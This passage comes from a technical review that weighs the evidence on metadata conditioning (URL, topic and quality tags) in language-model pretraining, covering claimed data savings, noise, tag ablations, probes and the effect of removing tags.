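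These extra runs show that MeCo raises scores in several settings, but they don't measure a saving in data. Only the 1.6-billion-parameter model on DCLM has a longer standard run to compare with, so the 33% saving comes from one combination of model size and corpus.

### How much of the gain could be noise

Because pretraining is expensive, Gao and colleagues trained each model once. To estimate the variance, they took the standard model at 90% of its training and finished the run three times, each time on different documents. The three averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A gain of 1.0 is about ten times that standard deviation.

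But the three models shared their starting parameters and their first 144 billion tokens. They differed only in the last stretch of training, when the learning rate was at about an eighth of its peak and they could no longer change much, so the check leaves out most of the randomness in a pretraining run. On OpenBookQA, for example, the three models scored 46.0, 46.2 and 45.8, although the shared model's score had moved by six points earlier in training.

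The choice of test questions also introduces error. To save time, the group sampled 1,000 questions per benchmark, which gives one model's ten-benchmark average a standard error of roughly half a point. The error in the difference between two models is harder to estimate, because they answered the same questions and probably missed many of the same ones, but it could also be about half a point. Repeating the end of training can't reveal this error, since all three models answered the same questions.

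Other evidence suggests that run-to-run noise isn't very large. Three more MeCo models, trained with full URLs, scrambled URLs or machine-written topics as tags, averaged between 56.6 and 56.8. All four tagged runs are within 0.2 points of each other, so the MeCo result is unlikely to be high by chance. But they are all compared with the same standard model, whose score could be low by chance. The results are consistent with a true gain of between 0.5 and 1.5 points, which corresponds to a data saving of about 20% to 45% on these ten benchmarks.

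### The saving does not appear in perplexity

Measured by perplexity on untagged text, MeCo saves no data. The standard model trained on 160 billion tokens has a perplexity of 13.2, MeCo has 13.3, and the standard model trained on 240 billion tokens has 12.9. The extra 80 billion tokens lower the standard model's average loss per token by about 0.023 nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits), while MeCo's loss is about 0.008 nats higher than that of the 160-billion-token standard model.

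Gao and colleagues reply that perplexity often fails to predict benchmark scores, and cite earlier studies that found the same. This defence is reasonable, because average loss weights every token equally, and a model could get better at answering science questions without getting measurably better at predicting the average web page. Still, the claimed saving should be limited to benchmark scores. A MeCo model trained on 160 billion tokens matches the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 240 billion, but the extra data is more useful for someone who wants a better general predictor of text.

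### The EPFL study

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Their main tagged run interleaved full URLs with empty tags in the 90:10 ratio described earlier. They averaged the scores over nine benchmarks, with no URL in the prompt.

| Training | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
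|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Empty tag on every sequence | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full URLs, interleaved | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | 46.7 |

The control run with empty tags shows that the marker tokens have no effect by themselves, so any benefit must come from the URL between them.

On five-shot tests, the model trained with interleaved URLs reached the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens, a saving of 40%. Fan and colleagues got this figure by finding where the tagged model's curve crossed that score, without training a longer standard model. A noisy curve can reach that score early by chance, which exaggerates the saving. But the learning rate was still at about 44% of its peak at 60 billion tokens, and a run planned to finish there would probably have scored higher, so the method may also understate the saving.

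This result is stronger than MeCo's in that the tagged model scored higher than the standard model on all nine benchmarks, so the average gain doesn't depend on one or two of them. The largest gain was 3.1 points on ARC-Easy, followed by gains of 1.3 to 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge and PIQA. Scores on Social IQA and Lambada, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, improved by only 0.2 points. The ARC-Easy gain is consistent with the gains on simple science questions in the Princeton runs.

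On zero-shot tests, the tagged model's lead shrinks to only 0.2 points. It scores 2.1 points higher than the standard model on PIQA but 2.7 lower on WinoGrande. Adding five solved examples raises the tagged model's average by 0.9 points and leaves the standard model's unchanged. The MeCo run follows the same pattern, trailing standard training by half a point on zero-shot tests and matching it on five-shot tests.

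This is what we would expect from Higuchi and colleagues' grammar experiment, where tagged training helped only when the prompt was long enough to reveal its source. But it doesn't prove that explanation, because solved examples also show a model how to format an answer, and tagged training may, for some unrelated reason, have changed how well the model uses them. A cleaner test would lengthen the prompt with ordinary text from the same source instead of solved questions.

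The Princeton paper doesn't compare MeCo with standard training on zero-shot tests. So all the evidence for a saving in data comes from five-shot tests, and the one direct zero-shot comparison between these recipes and standard training found almost no difference.

### Repeating the URL result

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues repeated their URL run with different random seeds. The average of three runs was 47.7, 0.1 below the original score. This is the best check on run-to-run noise in the literature on data savings, and it makes it unlikely that the saving came from a lucky tagged run.

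The comparison is still uneven because the group averaged over three seeds only for configurations that had beaten standard training. Its scores for the standard model are identical to those in the first paper, so the baseline of 46.7 comes from a single run. The run with empty tags serves as a second baseline, and it also averaged 46.7. Together, these results indicate that the benefit of interleaved URLs in this setting is close to one point, and they are stronger evidence than anything in the original MeCo paper.

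The URL run also reduced training perplexity faster than the standard run. The model could see the URL while it predicted the text, and Fan and colleagues attribute the lower loss to copying, because the end of a URL often summarizes the page in words that soon appear in the text. They found no clear relation between training loss and benchmark scores across their successful runs. As with MeCo, the evidence that the model learned more comes from the benchmarks rather than the training loss.

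### Why MeCo gave no gain at EPFL

Fan and colleagues didn't reproduce MeCo's improvement, and suggest that differences in data, model or evaluation software might be responsible. These are the main differences between the two studies:

| | Gao and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | DCLM, general web text | FineWeb-Edu, educational web text |
| Training tokens | 160 billion | 100 billion |
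| Peak learning rate | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Sequence length | 8,192 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Usual URL tag | Domain name | Full URL |
| Evaluation suite | OLMES | LM-Eval-Harness |
| Benchmarks not in the other study | OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA | Lambada |

The last row explains much of the difference between the two groups' results. The EPFL group didn't use OpenBookQA or TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks that accounted for 85% of MeCo's net gain in its main experiment. On the eight benchmarks that both groups used, MeCo gained 0.2 points at Princeton and lost 0.1 at EPFL. Given how noisy single runs are, those numbers hardly conflict. The EPFL result is better described as finding no benefit on benchmarks where the original benefit was already tiny.

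This doesn't explain why interleaved URLs did so much better than MeCo within the EPFL study. Those two runs shared a corpus, a peak learning rate and a set of benchmarks, so none of these can explain the gap unless it interacts with the recipe. The obvious difference between the runs is where the untagged text appeared in training, so the cooldown is a plausible cause.

The learning rate could matter here. At EPFL it was a tenth of the Princeton value throughout, including the cooldown. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a crude measure of how far training can move a model's parameters. By this measure, the EPFL model's parameters could move about an eighth as far after the tags were removed. Perhaps that wasn't enough for the model to adapt to untagged text. Interleaving avoids the problem because the model trains on untagged text throughout the learning-rate schedule.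 Nobody has tested this explanation, though running a few cooldowns at different learning rates from one tagged checkpoint would take fairly little compute.

The kind of URL probably matters less. When Gao and colleagues replaced domain names with full URLs, the MeCo average went from 56.7 to 56.8. The difference in evaluation suites is harder to rule out. OLMES tests each benchmark in two formats and keeps the better result, and it produces much higher scores on some tasks. The standard models scored 64.8 on CommonsenseQA at Princeton and 45.1 at EPFL, a gap that probably reflects the test format more than the models. A method could help in one format and not in the other. The two groups could resolve much of the uncertainty without new pretraining by running each other's saved models through their own tests.

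### Newer studies

Work from 2026 extends the method to new kinds of tag and to larger projects, but doesn't repeat the comparison between MeCo and standard training. *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) comes closest. Its tags describe a document's type of source, its style of content and how quickly its information goes out of date. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, writes the tags after reading each document and its URL.

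They trained models with 300 million and 600 million parameters from scratch on 8 billion tokens of DCLM, with and without such tags. The tagged models did better on most tasks in untagged five-shot tests, and they estimated the speed-up at about 30%. They report that the advantage grew when they extended training to 24 billion tokens. These results from a third group independently support the general idea, though the training runs are very short and the tags are quite different from URLs.

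A saving in data also doesn't necessarily save computation, because tagging the corpus takes computation too. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. Tagging a corpus with a 4-billion-parameter model therefore takes more than twice as much computation as training a 600-million-parameter model on it, if the tagger reads every document in full. Li and colleagues got comparable results from a tagger with 110 million parameters, which would make the added computation minor.

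In the same paper, Li and colleagues rescored the released 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on complete test sets instead of samples of 1,000 questions. Most results stayed within half a point of the originals, including 50.8 on OpenBookQA, but its TruthfulQA score dropped from 38.5 to 36.3. If the standard model's score stayed at 35.2, two-thirds of MeCo's apparent gain on TruthfulQA would disappear. They didn't rescore the standard model, so the corrected gap is unknown.

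Their own experiment at this size continues training the finished MeCo model on 8 billion more tokens. With the new tags, its average on a partly different set of ten benchmarks rose from 52.4 to 53.5, while continued training on untagged text lowered it to 51.6. This is evidence that the tags help in continued training, but it doesn't measure a saving in pretraining from scratch. It also shows that brief extra training can move the average by almost as much as the whole gain attributed to MeCo.

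*MAPLE* includes models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, each trained on 41.9 billion tokens of news. The tagged models reached any given perplexity after fewer tokens than the untagged ones. But they also had tags at test time, so part of this advantage comes from the information the tags give about each article.

In separate tests on models trained on news from one continent, supplying tags at inference appeared to contribute more than using them only in training. The saving therefore applies mainly to people who will supply a tag whenever they use the model. MAPLE also has no cooldown, and all its runs use the same random seed.

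### The scale of the evidence

The measured savings for URL tags come from models with 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters. The tagged runs used 100 to 160 billion tokens, and the longest standard run used 240 billion. MeCo scored 0.6 points higher in a single comparison at each of 3 and 8 billion parameters, but there is no estimate of how much data that gain represents. No published experiment compares the method with matched standard training beyond 8 billion parameters.

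Developers have used tags at a far larger scale without publishing such a comparison. The 196-billion-parameter model in *Step 3.5 Flash* trained on 17.2 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the main MeCo run. StepFun ran controlled experiments on other design choices, including one on attention layouts that trained 30-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens each. The technical report gives a rationale for tags and cites earlier papers, but it doesn't report results with and without them. The finished model performs well, but that doesn't show how much the tags contributed.

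The saving could shrink or grow in a run of many trillions of tokens. If tags mainly help a model through an early period when it is bad at recognizing sources, the benefit would fade over such a long run. If they mainly help with rare facts, the benefit could persist, because a corpus of any size contains rare facts. MeCo's lead grew over most of its 160-billion-token run, which is evidence against very early fading, but the run is too short to distinguish between the two possibilities. A pair of runs at 8 billion parameters and a few trillion tokens would be informative, and any large developer could afford them.

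It is also unknown whether the advantage survives post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Gao and colleagues didn't study this, and Fan and colleagues list the effect on post-training as an open question. *MAPLE* includes chat-tuned versions of its models, but uses them to test whether answers change with the user's country, not whether tagged pretraining saved data. A one-point lead on five-shot benchmarks could easily vanish after much more training, or it could persist if tagged pretraining gives the model knowledge that instruction tuning doesn't supply.

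Some recent work uses tags to control models rather than to save training data. Castillo and colleagues extend the work of Korbak and colleagues, replacing their "good" and "bad" labels with a large vocabulary of features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's internal activations. They feed these features in through a separate channel that text in the prompt can't alter. They aim to make a model harder to divert from its intended behavior, and for that purpose it matters little whether tags save a third of the training data or none.

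## Ablations and probes: which metadata helps, and why

Researchers have tested what makes a tag useful by changing the tag and repeating the pretraining run. These *ablations* suggest that a tag doesn't need a readable meaning, and that detailed tags usually work better than broad ones. It is much less clear why tags help. Most differences between tags are half a point or less on a benchmark average, so the ranking of tags is less certain than the finding that tags help.

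### Replacing the domain names in MeCo

Gao and colleagues repeated their 1.6-billion-parameter run with six other kinds of tag. The table shows five-shot averages with no tag in the prompt. The last column leaves out OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, which accounted for most of MeCo's gain in the main experiment.

| Tag in training | Example | Ten benchmarks | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 | 59.5 |
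| Domain name (MeCo) | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| Full URL | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Hashed domain name | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| Model-written topic | technology leader biography | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Top 0.2% of domains | en.wikipedia.org, or "unknown" | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Top 2% of domains | en.wikipedia.org, or "unknown" | 56.3 | 59.8 |
| Ending only | org | 56.2 | 59.3 |

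The hashed run is the most informative. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string each time a domain appeared. The strings still showed which pages came from the same site, but gave no other information about the site. The score didn't change, so they concluded that tags help by grouping documents.

A formula from Castillo and colleagues helps explain this. Let $C$ be the text so far, $Y$ the text that follows and $F$ an extra signal such as a tag. A perfect predictor has an average loss of $H(Y \mid C)$ without the signal and $H(Y \mid C, F)$ with it. The difference is

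$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

which is the information that the signal adds to what the text already shows. Hashing gives every domain its own string, so it leaves this quantity unchanged. After enough pages from one site, "7dsjuj3a-olp0" indicates whatever those pages have in common, just as "en.wikipedia.org" does. Hashing only destroys the resemblance between names. A model can guess what an unfamiliar site is like from a name such as "physicsforums.com", or learn that sites ending in "edu" tend to be similar. The hashed run suggests that such guesses contribute little to the benchmark gain.

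This result doesn't show that any grouping of pages would help. A stricter control would keep the same strings at the same frequencies but assign them to pages at random, and Gao and colleagues don't report such a run. The result also applies only to inference without tags. Steering with an invented domain name requires a model that has learned to interpret domain names, and the hashed model was trained with hashes in their place.

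Two of the runs kept only the most common domains and labelled every other page "unknown". One kept the top 0.2% of domains, which have more than about 1,000 pages each and cover 42% of the corpus. The other kept the top 2%, which have more than about 100 pages each and cover 65%. Both runs scored below MeCo, and Gao and colleagues infer that rare domains help too. That inference is shaky, because the run that labelled more of the corpus didn't score higher than the other, and on the other eight benchmarks the run with the fewest named domains came first. These are single runs with an error of perhaps half a point. Only the last-place ranking of bare endings, which sort the whole web into a few enormous groups, looks stable.

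### The price of a label

The topic run shows that labels based on a page's content can work about as well as labels based on its source, but it didn't save computation. Writing the topics roughly doubled the run's computation, to about 3,000 GPU hours, and the model scored 56.6. The standard model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 56.7 after 2,304 GPU hours. Gao and colleagues included the run for analysis and don't recommend the method.

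Labelling looks more worthwhile for a large developer, because a corpus needs labelling only once, however many models train on it, and the cost doesn't grow with the size of those models. Li and colleagues also found that a small classifier can do the labelling. Still, an expensive label has to help more than the URL, which is free, and none of these experiments shows a content label clearly helping more.

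### Detailed labels and broad ones

In their first study, Fan and colleagues found that only URLs helped. Quality scores and topic labels made no difference on five-shot tests. Their second study, *Beyond URLs*, which Fan and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, revises that conclusion. They tried more detailed versions of both labels on the same corpus and model, with these five-shot averages over nine benchmarks:

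| Tag before the text | Number of different labels | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7 |
| Quality score, rounded | 3 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, times ten | 26 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | No limit | 47.3 |
| Full URL | Nearly one per page | 47.7 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that fine detail makes a tag effective. By the formula above, a detailed quality score is at least as informative as a rounded one, since the rounded score can be worked out from it. But the number of labels can't fully explain the results, because a score with 26 values helped while a scheme with 576 categories did not. The two topic schemes also differ in who produced the labels. Trained classifiers assigned the fixed categories, while a much larger language model wrote the free ones. Better labels might explain some of the difference in results.

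The contrast also relies heavily on CommonsenseQA, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the two quality scores and more than half of the gap between the two topic schemes. Scores on this benchmark are noisy. The standard model got 45.1, while the control run with empty tags got 43.5. The averages for the detailed labels come from three runs each, but those for the broad labels come from one. Detail probably helps, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

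In the first study, which used real text, the rounded quality score lowered the zero-shot average from 46.7 to 45.8, even though it has only three values. Full URLs, which are different for nearly every page, did no harm. The grammar experiments by Higuchi and colleagues had instead suggested that very detailed tags would do the most damage on short prompts.

*MAPLE* compared tags on news articles, using models with 1 billion parameters. Tags with only a URL lowered perplexity nearly as much as tags that also included the country, the continent or both. URLs often reveal the country anyway, through endings such as ".in" or the name of a regional newspaper. A country or continent alone helped less. These tests supplied the tags at inference, so they mainly measure how much information each tag contains about an article, and can't show which tag improves what a model learns. In another test,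 models trained without any news from one continent predicted that continent's news worse, with or without tags, so the tags didn't make up for the missing text.

All the runs in this comparison and the previous ones used fairly small models, and the best level of detail may depend on model size. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that small models were misleading in StepFun's experiments on training data, because they had too little capacity to memorize rare patterns. StepFun therefore tested its data choices on a model with 30 billion parameters. A model of that size might make more use of domains that appear only a few times.

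### Adding one useful tag to another

In the EPFL runs, a tag combining a URL with a quality score never helped as much as the more useful of the two alone. In the first study, adding the rounded quality score to the URL brought the average down to 46.1, below standard training. Adding the fixed topic categories instead brought it to 46.7, and adding both brought it to 46.0. In the second study, a URL with the detailed quality score made the model learn faster early on, but by the end it was no better than a model trained without metadata.

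The longer tags did worse, so tag length can't be the reason URLs work. The results are otherwise hard to explain. A perfect predictor could ignore a label that didn't help, so the problem must lie in how the network learns. Fan and colleagues suggest that the labels send conflicting signals, because the URL groups pages one way and the quality score groups them another. Alternatively, a fuller tag may leave the model less to work out from the text and so make it more dependent on the tag. Neither idea has been tested directly. This is a risk for developers who put several kinds of metadata in one tag, as StepFun did, though StepFun's tags and training scale were very different.

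### The parts of a URL

The URL was the best tag in both EPFL studies, so Fan and colleagues divided it into three parts and trained a model on each.

| Part | Example | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | https:// | 46.6 |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 47.2 |
| Path | /wiki/Metadata | 46.9 |
| Whole URL | https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata | 47.7 |

The domain name accounts for about half of the gain, and the path also contributes. In Princeton's experiments, the full URL also beat the domain name, by 0.4 points on the eight benchmarks that both groups used, which is close to the 0.5 in this table.

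A model's attention can be a misleading guide to which metadata helps, as the URL prefix shows. For each token a transformer processes, each attention head distributes a total weight of one over the tokens up to that point. When Fan and colleagues ran their URL-trained model on 100 documents, a large share of the weight went to the prefix, which is practically the same for every page. This is an *attention sink*. The weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and a constant token near the start can take the surplus without harm. The model trained with only the prefix did no better than standard training, so the prefix contributed nothing to the gain even though it drew the most attention.

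The URL's path contains most of the words that the model can copy into its predictions, which Fan and colleagues call the *copying effect*. In the run with only the path, training loss fell almost as fast as it did with the full URL, but the benchmark average rose by only 0.2 points. The path did more than any other part of the URL to make the training text predictable, but another part improved the model more. We can't use $I(Y; F \mid C)$ to predict which tags will help on benchmarks, because a bit of information about a name in the opening line adds as much to it as any other bit.

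### Labels after the text

Fan and colleagues also trained models to predict a tag placed after the text. They reasoned that this would push the model to keep a useful summary of the document in its internal activations.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full URL | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, times ten | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |
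| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Models trained with free-form topics or rounded quality scores placed after the text matched the final score of standard training with about 20% fewer tokens. The gain from topics is narrower than the gain from URLs. It comes entirely from ARC-Easy and Lambada, and the small gains and losses on the other benchmarks nearly cancel out.

For quality scores, the pattern reverses, and a rounded score helps more than a detailed one. Fan and colleagues checked whether the model trained on detailed scores had failed to learn to predict them, but its predictions were very accurate. They propose that it learned this task too much at the expense of others. Consistent with this, their probes of internal activations found that it represented quality slightly better than the model trained on rounded scores, and topic worse. But the benchmark evidence of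 harm is weak. On Social IQA, the detailed-score model got 36.5 and the rounded-score model got 40.6, while on the other eight benchmarks the two are practically equal, with the detailed-score model very slightly ahead.

Castillo and colleagues also train their model to predict labels. After each segment of text, the model predicts which of 844 features will appear in the next one, a task given a tenth of the weight of ordinary text prediction. Their purpose is different, though. They want the model to supply its own control signals when no person has chosen any.

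Labels placed after the text give modest gains, which can't be explained in the usual way, by the tag making the document easier to predict, because the model sees the tag only after the document. Free-form topics gave the same average score whether they came before or after the text, so at least some of their benefit must have another cause.

### Tags with no information

Fan and colleagues also tried tags that contained no metadata. They added five new tokens to the vocabulary and put the same five in front of 90% of training sequences. The average rose to 47.1. This gain of 0.4 points over standard training is nearly half the gain from URLs.

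Even after training, the five new tokens can't hold information about the document that follows, because in this kind of model a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only how strongly later tokens attend to them can vary. Fan and colleagues measured this attention on machine-written documents of low, medium and high quality. Tokens in the high-quality documents attended much less to the fourth new token, and attention patterns differed more between quality levels than within them. The patterns showed no such separation by topic or format.

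They conclude that a model can learn to encode quality on its own. The attention patterns are consistent with that, but they don't show that the encoding caused the higher score. The machine-written documents may also have differed in vocabulary or sentence length, and those differences could produce the same patterns. A simpler explanation for the higher score is that five extra trainable tokens gave the network useful working space. The control run with only the two empty markers showed no gain, so if this is right, two extra tokens were too few. Training with one, two, five and ten tokens would help test this explanation.

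### What the probes find

Fan and colleagues also trained probes on their models' activations to find out what had changed inside the network, which benchmark scores can't show. Each probe was a small three-layer network trained to classify a document from the activations at its hundredth token, or at its last token if the document was shorter. The models received no metadata during probing, only empty markers where they expected markers.

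The probes had three tasks. For quality, they had to sort 15,000 educational web pages into three levels. For topic, they had to sort 20,000 pages into 20 categories. For writing style, they had to identify which of 13 writers wrote each of 2,157 *Guardian* articles. Probes on the later layers identified every author correctly, so the main comparison uses a middle layer, where differences are still visible.

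The standard model came last on all three tasks. Models trained with URLs or free-form topics did best on authorship, and those trained with URLs or detailed quality scores did best on quality. On topic, the best models were trained with a detailed quality score before the text, or with a URL or free-form topic after it.

These results show that metadata changes what a network represents even when no tag is present. They also fit the grammar experiments by Higuchi and colleagues, in which tagged models had trouble recognizing the source only when prompts were short. The EPFL probes read the model after as many as 100 tokens, when the text has usually provided many clues to its source. Probing at the fifth or tenth token would test whether training with URLs weakens early recognition of the source in real text.

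Two results make it hard to credit the benchmark gains to better representations. Models trained with *broad* labels did no better on benchmarks than the standard model, even though probes identified topics more accurately in them. And when Fan and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5, a family of stronger models, probe accuracy was higher, and it rose further from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. If better models generally have higher probe scores, the tagged models' high scores might only be another sign that they are better.

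### KoCo's three-part labels

The labels in Li and colleagues' *KoCo* combine 10 types of source, 11 types of content and 4 levels of stability, for 440 possible combinations. Stability ranges from "ephemeral" (such as stock prices) to "evergreen" (such as mathematics).

The labels are only moderately reliable. On 1,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter tagger agreed with much larger commercial models 82% of the time on source, 83% on content and 76% on stability. This may not be a serious problem, since a much smaller tagger worked well. The tagger's prompt is a bigger complication. It asks for a descriptive sentence, and its example answer includes the site's domain name and the field of knowledge. The tags may therefore have contained much of the information in MeCo's tags, and more. In the runs from scratch, Li and colleagues compare KoCo only with untagged training, so it is impossible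 to tell how much the three-part scheme adds beyond the domain name.

The reported gains vary a lot between benchmarks. For the 600-million-parameter model, tags raised the average from 35.7 to 37.0. The whole increase comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format and length. The score there rose from 9.7 to 22.8, while the average of the other nine benchmarks fell very slightly. The untagged model's 9.7 looks like an accident, since the untagged model with half as many parameters scored 21.9.

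The longer run, with 300 million parameters and 24 billion tokens, is better evidence. Its average rose from 38.2 to 40.8, with gains of 11.4 points on CommonsenseQA, 10 on COPA (a test of cause and effect) and 4.1 on ARC-Easy. This is a bigger gain than in any URL run, but it comes from a single run of a very small model.

Li and colleagues also tested whether all three parts of the label are necessary, by repeating their continued training of the MeCo model with one part missing. The average score was 53.48 with the full label, 53.43 without the source, 53.46 without the content and 53.32 without the stability. These differences are far too small to confirm, as they claim, that each part contributes something different. COPA has only 100 questions, so one more correct answer on it raises the ten-benchmark average by 0.1, more than the effect of removing either the source or the content.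 A fairer reading is that any two parts worked as well as all three.

Evidence about the inside of the KoCo model is also limited. On 1,024 unseen documents, perplexity was 5.87 with the correct tag and 6.04 with a random one, a difference of about 0.03 nats per token. This shows that the model uses the tags, but the benefit over no tag is probably smaller, because a wrong tag can mislead the model. In a two-dimensional plot of activations, 20 factual statements and 20 opinions formed separate clusters for the KoCo model and overlapped for the standard one. The plot illustrates a difference between the models, but 40 chosen sentences are weak evidence for it.

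### Competing explanations of the gain

Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why models trained with tags need less data. One is that the model adjusts its data mixture, learning more from useful sources and less from others. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment showed that this can happen when a token marks the useful text. The results with hashed domains are also consistent with this hypothesis, since a model could learn which strings go with useful pages.

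Several other results count against this as the main explanation. A quality score should then be the ideal tag, but the rounded score didn't help and the detailed one helped less than the URL. URLs also raised scores by about a point on FineWeb-Edu, which contains only pages that had already passed a quality threshold. And a tag after the text comes too late to affect how much the model learns from the words before it, yet free-form topics worked equally well there. The mixture hypothesis could still account for part of the gain from URLs. Researchers could test it by comparing tagged and standard models on facts from individual websites. If the hypothesis is right, the tagged model should know more from some sites and less from others.

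Their other hypothesis is that metadata leads the model to build better-structured representations of the corpus, whether or not the model learns which parts are good. This fits more of the evidence, including the probe results and the results for meaningless strings, for topics as well as sources, and for labels placed after the text. But it rules out very little, because almost anything that improves a model could count as better structure. Also, the broad topic labels improved the structure that the probes measured without improving the benchmark scores.

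Copying from URLs is a good explanation for why training loss falls faster, but not for why benchmark scores rise. Hashed domains and two-digit quality scores contain nothing useful to copy, yet both raised benchmark scores. The URL path offers the most to copy, but it raised benchmark scores less than the domain name did.

Tags may also help simply by making training steadier. Fan and colleagues tracked the size of the gradient, which determines how strongly each batch of text pushes on the model's parameters. The standard run had higher spikes than the tagged runs that beat it. Tags could have this effect without carrying any information, so this is one of the few explanations consistent with the result for the five learnable tokens. But the comparison leaves out the runs with broad labels, which didn't beat standard training. If their gradients were just as smooth, smoothness isn't what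 raised the scores. The logs from those runs should be enough to check this without further training.

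## Experiments on removing the metadata

A model that has seen a tag on every training document does badly when the tag is missing. Developers can prevent this by including some untagged text, either at the end of training or mixed in throughout. It is much less clear how the choice of untagged text affects what the model does by default.

### A model trained only on tagged text

Gao and colleagues repeated their main 1.6-billion-parameter run with a domain name in front of every document and no cooldown. Here are its five-shot scores without tags, next to those of the standard model and MeCo:

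| Benchmark | Standard | Always tagged | Change from standard | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 64.8 | 37.2 | −27.6 | 63.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.7 | 28.8 | −13.9 | 44.1 |
| HellaSwag | 66.7 | 61.5 | −5.2 | 67.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 46.0 | 42.6 | −3.4 | 51.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.1 | 72.4 | −2.7 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | 36.1 | 33.9 | −2.2 | 36.3 |
| Social IQA | 54.2 | 52.1 | −2.1 | 52.6 |
| WinoGrande | 62.0 | 60.5 | −1.5 | 64.2 |
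| PIQA | 74.3 | 72.9 | −1.4 | 73.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 35.2 | 41.0 | +5.8 | 38.5 |
| **Average** | **55.7** | **50.3** | **−5.4** | **56.7** |

CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge account for about three-quarters of the net loss. On ARC-Challenge, the always-tagged model scored only a few points above chance, which is about 25%.

The other drops in score are smaller, but scores rise slowly late in training, so a couple of points can represent a lot of data. On HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA and WinoGrande, the always-tagged model scored about as well as the standard model did after 80 billion tokens, halfway through its training. The higher TruthfulQA score does little to offset these drops, because the standard model's score on that benchmark also fell as it learned more.

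### Why two benchmarks suffered most

A missing tag should matter little in a five-shot test, because the solved examples already show the model what kind of text it is reading. This is consistent with the modest losses on most benchmarks, but not with the collapse on two of them. The way the tests score answers may partly explain the collapse.

Gao and colleagues used the evaluation suite described in *OLMES* (2024). In one of its two formats, the suite compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. Answers with unusual wording start at a disadvantage, so on CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA the suite divides each probability by the probability of the same answer after the bare prompt "Answer:". The score for an answer $a$ is

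$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid \text{question})}{P(a \mid \text{``Answer:''})}.$$

Suppose the right answer has probability 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the bare prompt, while a wrong answer has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. The ratios are 200 and 10, so the model gets the question right. If the right answer instead had probability 0.0005 after the bare prompt, its ratio would be 4, and the model would get the question wrong even though the probabilities after the question were the same.

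In the always-tagged run, every document began with "URL:" and a domain name, so the model was never trained on a document that began with "Answer:". That one word also gives almost no information about the source. A five-shot score on these three benchmarks therefore depends partly on a one-word prompt. In Higuchi and colleagues' grammar experiments, tagged models did worst on very short prompts.

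The two ARC benchmarks support this explanation. Both consist of school science questions in the same layout, but for ARC-Easy the suite adjusts scores for answer length and doesn't use the bare prompt. The model lost 2.7 points on ARC-Easy, compared with 13.9 on ARC-Challenge. OpenBookQA is evidence against the explanation, because the suite uses the bare prompt there and the model lost only 3.4 points. So the explanation is incomplete at best. Rescoring the saved model on all three benchmarks with the ARC-Easy method would test the explanation without new training.

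This is also relevant to MeCo's largest gain, on OpenBookQA. Training could change that score by changing the probabilities the model assigns to text after "Answer:", even if the model learned no more science.

The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge despite the collapse. The MeCo run followed the same recipe for its first 144 billion tokens, then had a cooldown of 16 billion untagged tokens at a low learning rate. It finished with 63.8 on CommonsenseQA and 44.1 on ARC-Challenge. Sixteen billion tokens of standard training from scratch, at a much higher learning rate, scored only 56.0 and 34.2. The cooldown therefore probably taught the model to use existing knowledge when the tag was missing, rather than teaching it all of that knowledge from scratch.

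### Interleaving compared with a cooldown

Gao and colleagues also tried interleaving tagged and untagged documents in a 90:10 ratio. The table compares this with cooldowns of three lengths. The last column again leaves out OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA.

| Where the untagged text goes | Ten benchmarks | Other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (standard training) | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| Nowhere | 50.3 | 52.4 |
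| 10%, interleaved | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Last 10% (MeCo) | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| Last 20% | 56.8 | 60.0 |
| Last 30% | 56.2 | 59.2 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that a cooldown gives better and more consistent gains than interleaving. But MeCo's average lead over interleaving is only 0.3 points, and it comes entirely from one of the ten benchmarks, ARC-Easy, where MeCo scored 3.2 points higher. ARC-Easy scores are also fairly noisy, ranging from 73.8 to 75.1 across the three standard models in the group's noise check.

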